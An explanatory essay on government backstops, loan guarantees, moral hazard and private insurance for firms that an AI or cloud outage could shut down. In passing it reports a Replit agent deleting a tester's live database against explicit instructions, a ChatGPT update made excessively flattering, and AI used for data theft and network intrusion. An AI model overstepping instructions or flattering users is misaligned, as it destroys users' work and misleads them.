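# Public backstops and moral hazard when AI failures cripple firms

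## What is a public backstop, and which firms might need one?

A public backstop is a government promise to carry losses or credit risk that private parties will not carry. Governments have made such promises to homebuyers, exporters and airlines, sometimes years before any trouble and sometimes in the weeks after it. Backstops are now relevant to artificial intelligence because many firms run part of their business on models that another company builds and hosts. If such a model fails for long enough, a sound firm can run out of money, and its government then has to decide whether to help. However, firms that expect help may spend less on avoiding the failure.

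### A distributor with three weeks of cash

A hypothetical distributor supplies restaurants. It sells £1 million of goods a week, pays £800,000 for them, spends £150,000 on wages, rent, vehicle leases and loan payments, and keeps £50,000 as profit. An outside company's AI model forecasts demand, orders the stock and plans the delivery routes, and the staff who used to do this work left two years ago. The model fails and stays down for five weeks. The distributor stops buying and selling goods, but it still has to pay £150,000 a week in running costs. It needs £750,000 to get through the five weeks and has £450,000 in the bank, which lasts three.

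The distributor is an AI-dependent firm, meaning one that cannot carry on its main business for long without AI systems, which other companies usually supply. The company that develops or hosts the model is its AI supplier. Whether to rescue firms that sell AI is a separate question from whether to rescue firms that use it, and Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* takes up the question of sellers. The distributor is at risk of operational collapse, a stoppage of core operations long enough to endanger the firm's survival. How long that takes depends on the firm; a rival with four months of cash would find the same outage expensive and embarrassing but would survive it.

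In week four the distributor is illiquid, meaning it lacks the cash to pay its bills now. It is probably not insolvent, which would mean that its debts exceed what it is worth. The shortfall is £300,000, or six weeks of ordinary profit, and a bank would lend that much if it were sure the firm would recover. But the bank has to guess when the model will come back and how many restaurants have found another wholesaler in the meantime. If most of them have, the firm may be insolvent after all. A loan fixes illiquidity, but lending to an insolvent firm mostly moves the loss from its existing creditors to the new lender.

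The best data on this come from the pandemic. The OECD's *Corporate sector vulnerabilities during the Covid‑19 outbreak* uses the accounts of almost one million firms in 16 European countries to estimate how many would run out of cash if their sales fell by between 15 and 100 percent, depending on the sector. Without government help, 20 percent would run out after one month, 30 percent after two and 38 percent after three. Most of these firms were profitable and viable, and only about 10 percent were close to insolvency, but around 28 percent lacked the collateral to borrow more. Much of the cash shortage arises because costs are assumed to fall more slowly than sales, with a 10 percent drop in sales cutting a firm's wage bill by only 2 percent in the short run.

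An AI failure would affect a firm's cash and costs much as the 2020 lockdowns did, but the shock itself is less comparable. Lockdowns closed whole sectors by law and kept customers at home. An AI outage would stop only the firms that depend on the failed system, and their customers could go elsewhere the same day. Those firms might permanently lose business that a restaurant closed in 2020 only postponed.

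### How many firms are in this position?

Surveys of AI use do not measure how many firms depend on AI. *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), a survey bulletin from the UK's Office for National Statistics, reports that 29 percent of businesses used some form of AI in June 2026, as did 49 percent of those with 250 or more employees. The most common use was generating text, at 17 percent. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails can keep operating without it for five weeks.

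The survey also leaves out finance, insurance and energy supply, where a stoppage would do wide damage. In finance the share is far higher. In *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, an opinion piece in Internet Policy Review, Claudia Koon Ghee Wee cites a survey by UK regulators in which 86 percent of financial firms reported using AI, some of them to detect fraud. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that power and water operators increasingly rely on AI for core operations, and that people will have fewer chances to step in as AI displaces staff. If they are right, operators become dependent on AI gradually, without any single decision that a regulator could point to.

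Low cash reserves are easier to document. ONS's January 2026 bulletin reported that 14 percent of trading UK businesses had no cash reserves in late December 2025. The share can be higher among transport firms. Motor Transport, a trade paper, reported ONS figures for the first half of one June in which 31.5 percent of transport and storage companies had no reserves and another 6.7 percent had less than a month's worth. The invented distributor, with its three weeks, would have had larger reserves than nearly a third of these companies.

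The clearest candidates for help are AI-dependent firms that are solvent but short of cash and unable to borrow. There is a separate case for helping firms whose closure would hurt others, such as water companies. The government may want their services to continue even if their shareholders lose everything.

### The forms of help, and who bears the loss

A rescue, or bailout, is public support for a particular firm or group of firms after it gets into trouble. A government can provide this support in several quite different forms, listed below, and can promise most of them in advance.

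| Form of help | What the state does | Who bears the loss if things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Promises a lender to repay some or all of a loan if the borrower defaults | The state for its share, the lender for the rest |
| Direct loan | Lends public money to the firm | The state, alongside the firm's other creditors |
| Advance payment | Pays early what it already owes the firm | The state, but only if it cannot settle the advance against later bills |
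| Grant | Gives the firm money | The state, from the first day, even if the firm recovers |
| Equity stake | Buys shares in the firm | The state and the other shareholders, before any creditor loses |
| Public reinsurance | Pays insurers' claims above an agreed level | The firm first, then its insurer, then the state |
| Cap on liability | Limits what the firm must pay to people it has harmed | Those people, unless the state compensates them |

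Advance payment is the cheapest of these measures for taxpayers where it can be used. In February 2024 a cyberattack took down Change Healthcare, which carries billing data between US healthcare providers and those who pay them. Hospitals and doctors kept treating patients but could not collect payment. CMS, the agency that runs the federal health insurance programme Medicare, advanced them more than $3.2 billion. CMS (2024) reported that it had recovered over 96 percent by mid-June. Like the distributor, these providers were hurt by a supplier's failure. But the method works only when the state is a large customer, and a restaurant wholesaler has no government payments to bring forward. The nearest equivalent for such a firm is permission to pay its taxes late. In the OECD simulation, tax deferral helped least of the measures tested and wage subsidies helped most.

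Governments often combine these forms. The US *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001), which became law eleven days after the September 11 attacks, aimed to keep the country's airlines viable. It offered up to $10 billion of federal credit and, according to the law firm Kreindler, limited the airlines' legal exposure. It also provided grants. *Aviation Assistance* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes $5 billion to compensate carriers for their losses. Part of that money was justified by the government's own order to ground the planes, a justification that would not apply to an AI outage.

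### How a loan guarantee works

The US Treasury defines a loan guarantee as a legally binding agreement to pay part or all of a debt if the borrower does not. The state makes this promise to the lender, and the borrower still owes the full debt.

The UK runs a standing loan guarantee scheme for smaller firms, and the distributor, with sales of £52 million a year, would fall just under its turnover limit of £54 million. Under the rules in the British Business Bank's *Growth Guarantee Scheme*, the firm applies to an accredited lender for, say, £300,000. The lender makes its usual credit and fraud checks, decides for itself and lends its own capital. If it can offer a comparable loan without the guarantee, it does. It must think the business viable and must turn away a "business in difficulty", so a distributor that applies in the first week of an outage may pass, while the same firm with unpaid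 wages in week four may not. The lender pays the state a fee and considers it when pricing the loan, so the borrower is likely to pay some of it.

Suppose the bank lends the £300,000, and the distributor repays £100,000 and then fails. The bank first goes through its normal recovery process and gets, say, £50,000 from selling the firm's assets, which leaves £150,000 unpaid. The guarantee covers 70 percent of that, so the state pays £105,000 and the bank loses £45,000. Bearing part of the loss gives the bank a reason to refuse hopeless borrowers, whereas under a full guarantee it could lend to anyone and collect the interest.

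Large companies can instead use the *Export Development Guarantee* from UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency. It covers up to 80 percent of the lender's risk on loans of at least £25 million, usually for up to five years. The lender normally pays the premium out of the loan interest, and the borrower pays a commitment fee on money it has not yet drawn.

Guarantees look cheap because the government pays nothing at the start, and they often appear to save money. *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projects $1.7 trillion of newly guaranteed loans and $216 billion of new direct loans for that year. Under the method used in the federal budget, these programmes save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime. Under CBO's preferred method, they cost $51.9 billion. Both methods use the same expected cash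 flows, but the budget method discounts them at the interest rate on government debt, while the preferred method includes the extra return a private investor would demand for bearing losses that rise when the whole economy is doing badly. A guarantee against AI failures would have this hidden cost to the extent that the failures were big enough to drag down the economy.

### Promises before the event, and help after it

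A government that promises help in advance has time to set the terms. It can charge a fee, exclude some firms, and require precautions. If it improvises help after a failure, it may have only days before wages are due, and the firm has paid nothing beforehand, though the government can still attach conditions and a price. The two can overlap, as in 2025, when ministers considered using the standing export guarantee for the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack, in a deal that UK Export Finance (2025) placed outside its normal underwriting criteria.

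Promises also differ in whether they are written down. An explicit promise is set out in a law or contract, as US federal mortgage insurance is. The White House's *Credit and Insurance* (2026) reports that the main fund for this insurance covered $1.6 trillion of mortgages at the end of 2025. A promise is implicit when lenders and managers only expect that the government would not let a certain firm fail, and act on that expectation. Parts of the government can disagree about what the state has promised. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under federal control, are on course to guarantee about $1.0 trillion of new mortgage securities in 2027. CBO counts those guarantees as government commitments, but the administration does not.

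A government can implicitly promise a rescue even when it says it will rescue nobody, because people doubt that it will keep its word. The commitment problem is the difficulty of keeping a promise not to rescue once refusing has become damaging.

### Moral hazard and the language of insurance

Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A driver with full insurance on a hire car will try a narrow parking space they would avoid in their own car.

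For the distributor, care would mean a contract with a second AI supplier, a few employees who can still plan a route, or more cash in reserve, all of which cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. How much an expected rescue reduces this spending depends on the rescue's terms, as a simple model shows later. Private insurers face the same problem and have tools against it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists safety standards as a condition of cover, lower prices for safer customers, audits, and refusal to pay after gross negligence. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the argument. An unplanned rescue has none of these safeguards in place beforehand.

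Suppose the distributor had insured itself against stoppages. Its five-week stoppage cost £1 million, of which £750,000 was running costs and £250,000 was lost profit. The premium is the price of the cover, say £20,000 a year. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the firm must bear itself, say £100,000. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay, say £400,000. The insurer pays £400,000 and the firm is left with £600,000. This £600,000 is the protection gap, the part of an economic loss that no insurance covers. Economists more often use the term for a whole country or type of disaster. The payment would still have kept the firm in business if it had arrived before the cash ran out.

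Suppose the insurer has sold the same policy to 2,000 distributors. Fires and burst pipes hit a few of them each year, and £40 million in annual premiums easily covers those claims. But if all 2,000 use the same AI model, one failure brings 2,000 claims in the same month, and the insurer owes £800 million, or twenty years of premiums. Losses that hit many firms at once from a common cause are called correlated losses. Insurers protect themselves by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance, which also has a retention and a limit.

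Reinsurers and the insurers who depend on them can withdraw too. Trout recounts that insurers cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it after the attacks of 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Building projects then stalled because banks often would not lend without that cover, and the US government eventually provided insurance or reinsurance at subsidised rates.

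## How could an AI failure shut down many firms at once?

The 2,000 insured distributors in the last example all stopped together because they used the same model. Real firms could stop together in four main ways. An AI supplier's service can go down, a model or AI agent can do damage inside the firms that use it, attackers can use AI to break in, and a supplier can go bankrupt or lose the right to sell. Incidents of each kind happened in 2025 or 2026, but most lasted hours or hit only a few firms. The best evidence on how one fault stops thousands of firms therefore comes from an older incident, a faulty security update in July 2024.

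### The supplier's service goes down

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three widely used AI services, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok, all failed. Anthropic reported errors at 6.23 am Pacific time and a fix at 9.16, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours and that OpenAI's trouble began at around 7.43 with a routing error.

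Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but there is a plausible partial one. SpaceXAI said that its computing centre in Memphis had failed, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents all the computing capacity at the same group's Colossus 1 data centre. OpenAI's failure came more than an hour later and may have been connected to the others in a different way, or not at all. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, suggests that people and software shut out of one service may have switched to another and strained it.

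A three-hour outage would hardly trouble the distributor, which has enough cash for three weeks. Disruptions to AI services typically add up to more than three hours, but they are spread over separate incidents. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service for software developers was available about 99.05 percent of the time over 90 days, which means roughly 20 hours of disruption. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of figures from the network-testing company Ookla, counts 51 days of marked disruption to AI services in early 2026, 39 of them at Claude. A call centre that answers customers with AI would lose business on each of those days, while a wholesaler could place its orders later in the day.

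Failures in the cloud services that host the models have lasted longer. In October 2025 a defect in Amazon's cloud business, AWS, left one database service without a working internet address. According to Tauschek, the fault spread to other AWS services, which had built up backlogs by the time the database returned. The episode lasted more than 14 hours, still far less than three weeks, and disrupted ChatGPT and the workplace tools Slack and Atlassian.

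### The AI does damage inside the firm

An AI model can do the wrong thing while the supplier's service is running normally. AI agents, which take actions instead of only giving advice, can damage a firm's records directly. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was testing it and had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data. Such a mistake usually harms one customer, but an update to the underlying model can change its behavior for every customer in the same week. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the update had made the model excessively flattering.

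A change like the one that caused the flattery might bankrupt a distributor if it happened in a model that orders stock. If an update led the distributor's model to order 50 percent too much fresh food for one week, the firm would owe an extra £400,000 for goods it could not sell, which is eight weeks of profit and most of its cash. The model's supplier could restore the old version in an hour, but the distributor would still have to pay for the food.

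Firms now limit this risk by restricting what agents may do. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2 percent let them act with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or trades.

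One firm's malfunction can also stop others if a regulator steps in. China's government reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after dozens of Baidu's cars lost function while in use, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack*. Competitors with working cars would have had to wait for new licences too.

### Attackers use AI to break in

Criminals were shutting down large firms' operations long before AI could help them. AI makes attacks cheaper and lets one group attack more firms at the same time. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not lock the victims' computers, so this was widespread data theft rather than a mass shutdown.

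More recent models can do much more. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. One of them did it at a median cost of $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network either, so a firm with staff watching its systems would be a harder target.

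Attackers can hit many firms at once when those firms run the same software. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Google report on how attackers use language models. When a software company publishes a security patch, attackers can use a model to work backwards from the patch to the flaw it repairs, and then exploit it. Every firm that has not yet installed the patch is exposed at the same time. These attacks can hit firms that use no AI, which a backstop limited to AI-dependent firms would not cover. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 57 percent of respondents rated the risk of AI-related cyber threats being exploited at scale as already high or severe, and 80 percent expected it to be high or severe within one to three years.

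### The supplier goes bankrupt or a government bars it

In 2025 a lender took most of the cash held by Builder.ai, a software company, and insolvency proceedings followed. An opinion piece in Internet Policy Review uses the case to show how little control customers have over a supplier's finances. Suppliers often rely on data centres owned by separate companies that borrowed to build them, so a customer may be several contracts away from the lenders who could decide whether the service continues.

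Governments can also cut off access to an AI supplier that is working normally. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A foreign firm that relies on a restricted model could lose access to it. If the firm's own government then compensated it, as the US compensated the airlines it had grounded in 2001, that government would be paying for another government's decision.

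These stoppages are less frequent than outages but could last much longer, because nobody is working to restore the service. Customers have to find a replacement, and may have to test and validate it before going back to work. After a bankruptcy, the time they have to do this depends partly on who pays to keep the old service running.

### How many firms share the same suppliers?

The most detailed figures come from a Bank of England and FCA survey, published on 26 October 2026, which drew 196 responses and found that 86 percent of financial firms were using AI. The share was 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022, although the regulators warned that differences in who responded limit the comparison.

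How widely firms use AI matters less here than how much they rely on outside suppliers for important work. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside companies supplied 39 percent of all the AI systems in the survey. They supplied 53 percent of the systems that firms rated highly material to their business, up from 35 percent two years earlier. About 7 percent of systems had that rating, so fewer than four in a hundred were both highly material and supplied from outside, but the failure of one such system may be enough to stop a firm. Firms also know less about the systems they buy than the ones they build. In the survey, 24 percent reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77 percent for their own, and 81 percent relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor.

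Concentration is clearest in cloud computing. The three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, compared with 73 percent in the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Estimates for AI models differ more. The top three model providers had a 44 percent share in the 2024 survey, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80 percent of deployments to three providers. The 2026 paper counts only foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on, but banks also use many smaller models built for a single task.

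Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 percent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's and 35 percent Anthropic's. These shares add up to 168 percent, so at least a third of the firms used two or more of the three. That is somewhat reassuring, but the firms may not be able to move a task from one provider to another in a week, because they may use each for a separate job.

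The UK Treasury has responded by designating Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which lets regulators directly oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that when a provider serves thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud services, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been designated.

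### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A single failure has already shut down many firms at once, in finance and well beyond it. CrowdStrike is a US security company whose Falcon software runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent Falcon a small update to its rules for spotting attacks. The update made Falcon try to read a twenty-first item of data where only twenty existed. Falcon read memory it should not have, and because it runs so deep in Windows, the whole computer crashed.

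CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already loaded it crashed again whenever they restarted. In most cases somebody had to start the machine in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the damage was large because the customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a company that models cloud failures for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had direct losses of $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, another modelling company, estimated worldwide insured losses of $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

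Recovery times differed widely between firms with the same fault. About 97 percent of the affected sensors were back online within a week. American, United and Delta all lost systems on the Friday. American and United were close to their normal schedules by the Monday, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at around $500 million. Its crew-tracking system could not clear the backlog of changes. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft, while Microsoft suggested that Delta had not modernised its technology as its rivals had. Whoever is right, the length of the stoppage depended on Delta's own systems as well as on the faulty file. This matters for moral hazard because a firm has some control over its losses even when it has none over the cause.

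The comparison with CrowdStrike's faulty update, which hit 8.5 million computers, only partly holds for AI. Most firms reach AI models over the internet, so a supplier that reverses a bad update restores every customer at once, without anyone having to visit each computer. But the CrowdStrike fault was obvious within minutes, while a model that gives subtly wrong answers might run for weeks before a customer notices. By then, its errors would be in the customer's own records.

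### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

Many firms can also fail in the same week by chance, or for only loosely connected reasons. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a run of outages hit large American organisations. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the US for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Outages then hit JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, the hotel group Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), which lost an internal network for classified messages. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received 6.4 million US reports in a week (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*).

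The timing led many people to suspect an attack, but officials in the Trump administration insisted there had been none, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). They and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, and Downdetector's research chief called the cluster "a bit of a coincidence". Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI agents had not caused it. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

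AI may have played an indirect part in at least one case. In October AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after this patching. The PHP patches cannot explain all the failures, since Microsoft began rolling out its defective fix in the summer, before the PHP alert. But if AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, firms will more often have to choose between patching quickly, which may break something, and patching slowly, which gives attackers time to study the patch. When the flaw is in widely used software, all its users face that choice within the same few days.

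### The arithmetic of correlated losses

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance in any year of a stoppage that costs the firm £10 million. If the stoppages are independent, about 10 firms stop in an average year, at a total cost of £100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is about 3 firms. Even bad years are therefore fairly mild, and more than 20 firms would stop in fewer than one year in 600.

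Now suppose all 1,000 firms rely on one AI supplier, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing in a way that stops them all. The average yearly cost is still £100 million, but on average the firms lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £10 billion in the other. If the firms split equally among three suppliers that fail independently, the result lies in between.

| How the 1,000 firms are exposed | Average yearly loss | Standard deviation | What a loss year looks like |
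|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stoppages | £100m | £31m | Around £100m, almost every year |
| Three independent suppliers, a third of the firms each | £100m | £574m | Around £3.3bn, about 3 years in 100 |
| One shared supplier | £100m | £995m | £10bn, 1 year in 100 |

Even a slight correlation between firms' stoppages can make the number of stoppages in a year much more variable. If each of N firms has a yearly chance p of stopping, and the stoppages of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of stoppages (the square of the standard deviation) is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Consider 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of stopping, and a correlation of only 0.01. If one firm stops, the chance that any other given firm also stops that year rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent, which nobody would notice from looking at two firms. But the standard deviation of the number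 of stoppages is more than 10 firms, compared with about 3 if there were no correlation.

Past records are a poor guide to this risk. If firms share a single supplier, there is a 60 percent chance of no losses in 50 years, and a government or insurer could conclude from that record that the danger was negligible. CSIS compares such a failure to terrorism or a pandemic, and many insurers have already asked to exclude AI losses from their policies.

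### What makes the loss smaller

The £10 billion figure assumes that every firm stops completely and stays stopped until it has lost £10 million. Many could carry on in some form. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that firms should prepare fallback procedures and use more than one model. Some work can wait in a queue, some can go to a smaller model, and staff can do some of it by hand.

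A firm that can keep part of its trade going may be able to survive a much longer outage. The distributor earns £200,000 a week over the cost of its goods and spends £150,000 on everything else. If a few employees could plan routes and place orders by telephone for half its usual trade, it would earn £100,000 and lose £50,000 a week. Its £450,000 in the bank would then last nine weeks instead of three, so it would get through the five-week outage with £200,000 left and no need for a loan.

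A second supplier removes most of the risk, but it protects a firm far less when the same cause can hit both suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in 10,000. If a tenth of each supplier's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as an outage at a data centre they share, that chance rises to about one in 900.

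Such shared causes do occur, and customers often cannot see them. In June 2025 Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company that carries and protects internet traffic, lost several services for almost two and a half hours because one of them stored data on a system that failed along with Google's. A customer that bought from both to be safe would have lost services at both. Tauschek advises firms to check who supplies each of their suppliers before treating two suppliers as independent, and to test the backup on real work in advance.

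The backup supplier also needs enough spare capacity for the firms that switch to it. One extra firm adds little load, but if 1,000 switch on the same morning and their software automatically repeats every failed request, they may overload the backup. A firm could pay to reserve capacity, but in most years it would go unused.

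## Can firms insure themselves privately against such losses?

Firms can buy insurance for the income they lose when their computers stop, and in 2025 insurers were competing to sell more of it. Insurers are much more cautious about covering the failure of a supplier whose customers could all claim at once, which is the risk that matters most to AI-dependent firms.

### What a cyber policy pays after a stoppage

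A cyber policy combines several kinds of cover. The insurer pays specialists to investigate an attack and restore systems, and it pays claims from people whose data leaked. If the firm's operations stop, business interruption cover pays the profit it would have made and the running costs it still has to meet. For the distributor, that comes to £200,000 a week.

Payment starts only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours. The AI outages of 3 September 2026 lasted around three hours, which would have been too short for any claim, and the AWS failure of October 2025 would have counted for only part of a day. Waiting periods help explain why insurers paid little after the CrowdStrike update. Insurance Edge's *Underinsured and Exposed* (2026) reports that many firms notified their insurers, but most had no extended outage and so no covered loss.

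If the failure happens at a supplier, the firm also needs dependent (or contingent) business interruption cover. Some policies cover only suppliers named in advance, or only attacks on a supplier and not ordinary faults. Jonathan Gray, chief underwriting officer of Pool Re, the UK's state-backed terrorism reinsurer, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that losses passed along a supply chain are "very difficult to price", and that insurers often offer only capped cover, if any.

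Such a cap could decide whether the distributor survives. Suppose its £400,000 limit applies only to failures of its own systems, and the policy caps supplier failures at £150,000. Its AI supplier goes down for five weeks, and the insurer promptly pays the full £150,000. Together with the £450,000 the distributor already has in the bank, that covers four weeks of running costs, so it runs out of money a week before the model comes back.

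Cyber policies also commonly exclude failures of the power grid or the wider internet. A firm whose biggest customer stops buying after an attack needs another extension, which insurers sell only up to a reduced limit, according to Lockton's *Cyber Insurance Market Update*. Losses may also be uninsured when a model keeps running but makes bad decisions. If the distributor's model orders £400,000 of food that nobody wants, there may have been no attack and no system failure, so an ordinary cyber policy may not cover the loss.

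Some newer products do cover bad output. The reinsurer Munich Re agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse, without anyone having to sue. The insurer AXA XL has extended its cyber policy to some generative AI risks, such as corrupted training data. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, notes that this extension is mainly for companies that develop and run their own models and may not help those that use a service such as ChatGPT. By definition, most AI-dependent firms use such a service.

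### Berliner's nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine tests for whether private insurers can cover a risk. In October 2025 the Geneva Association applied them to generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and judged that it fails three outright, all concerning whether insurers can calculate and bear the loss. By CSIS's count, the association found some difficulty with five more.

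| Test | What insurers need | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Hard to judge unless someone checks the system methodically |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can afford | Fails: faulty or malicious code could disrupt services very widely |
| Average loss | A moderate typical claim | Fails: fines and reputational damage can make single incidents very costly |
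| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate how often they happen | Little past data, and uses that differ widely |
| Information | Roughly equal knowledge on both sides | Fails: insurers struggle to see how customers manage their AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small firms most |
| Limits | Cover large enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
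| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Law | Cover that is legal, under settled rules | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

The most serious problem in insuring stoppages is the maximum possible loss, because one failure could bring claims from all 2,000 insured distributors at once. Signing up more distributors that use the same model would make the insurer's position worse.

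Insurers can estimate the average loss more easily for stoppages than for AI losses in general. CSIS illustrates how widely AI losses vary with Air Canada, which lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false answer, and Anthropic, which agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer can hardly set a premium from an average of those two. For a stoppage, it can find a distributor's weekly profit and costs in the firm's accounts, but it lacks a good estimate of how many weeks an outage might last.

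Unequal information makes moral hazard harder to control and causes adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy cover. This may already be happening. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 business customers in six countries and found more demand for AI insurance among firms that had suffered severe AI failures. Insurers also know little about how their existing customers use AI. In a mid-2025 survey quoted by CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London market, described insurers as "remote to insureds’ use of AI". An insurer selling stoppage cover could learn a good deal by asking the customer to run its business for a day without the model.

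The Geneva Association, which calls its ratings subjective, regards older kinds of AI built to predict or classify as fairly insurable. The distributor's forecasting model may well be of that kind, which would make its mistakes easier to insure. But if the company hosting the model failed, all of that company's customers would still stop operating at the same time.

Trout thinks critics make too much of missing data, since all new risks lack a loss history and insurers can test AI systems cheaply, which they could not do with nuclear reactors. Even so, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a US government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. His example shows that insurers can price a rare event with little data, but not that they can afford one that hits most of their customers. Trout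 himself says that pooling works poorly for catastrophes.

### The exclusions of 2026

Insurers have responded to this uncertainty mostly by rewriting their policies. The Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many US insurers use, drafted a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The clause became available to insurers on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests.

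Some exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover merely because a lawyer alleged that AI was involved. Other insurers cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of the usual limit. Insurers that get regulators' approval for exclusions don't have to use them, and AIG said after getting approval that it had no current plans to do so. Exclusions may also be hard to enforce. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that it can be difficult to prove whether AI helped to carry out a cyberattack.

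By contrast, a few specialists sell AI cover explicitly. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. That would be ample for the distributor, but it is far less than the roughly £300 million that Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, expected to lose from a cyberattack in April 2025.

Some policies expressly insure AI losses and others exclude them. Between the two is a large area of silent cover, where a policy written before generative AI became common neither mentions nor excludes AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found losses in all three categories. Many firms may not know which of these applies to their own policies. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60 percent of medium-sized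 and large firms believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI risks.

### Harm to others and the firm's own stoppage

Most of the new AI exclusions would not affect a claim for a stoppage, because they apply mainly to liability insurance, which pays claims that others bring against the firm. If the distributor's model mistakenly sent a restaurant food containing nuts and a diner fell ill, liability insurance would cover the diner's claim unless an AI exclusion removed that cover. The distributor's own lost income during an outage falls under its cyber policy, or occasionally its property policy. Reports that insurers are generally retreating from AI therefore overstate how much stoppage cover firms have lost so far.

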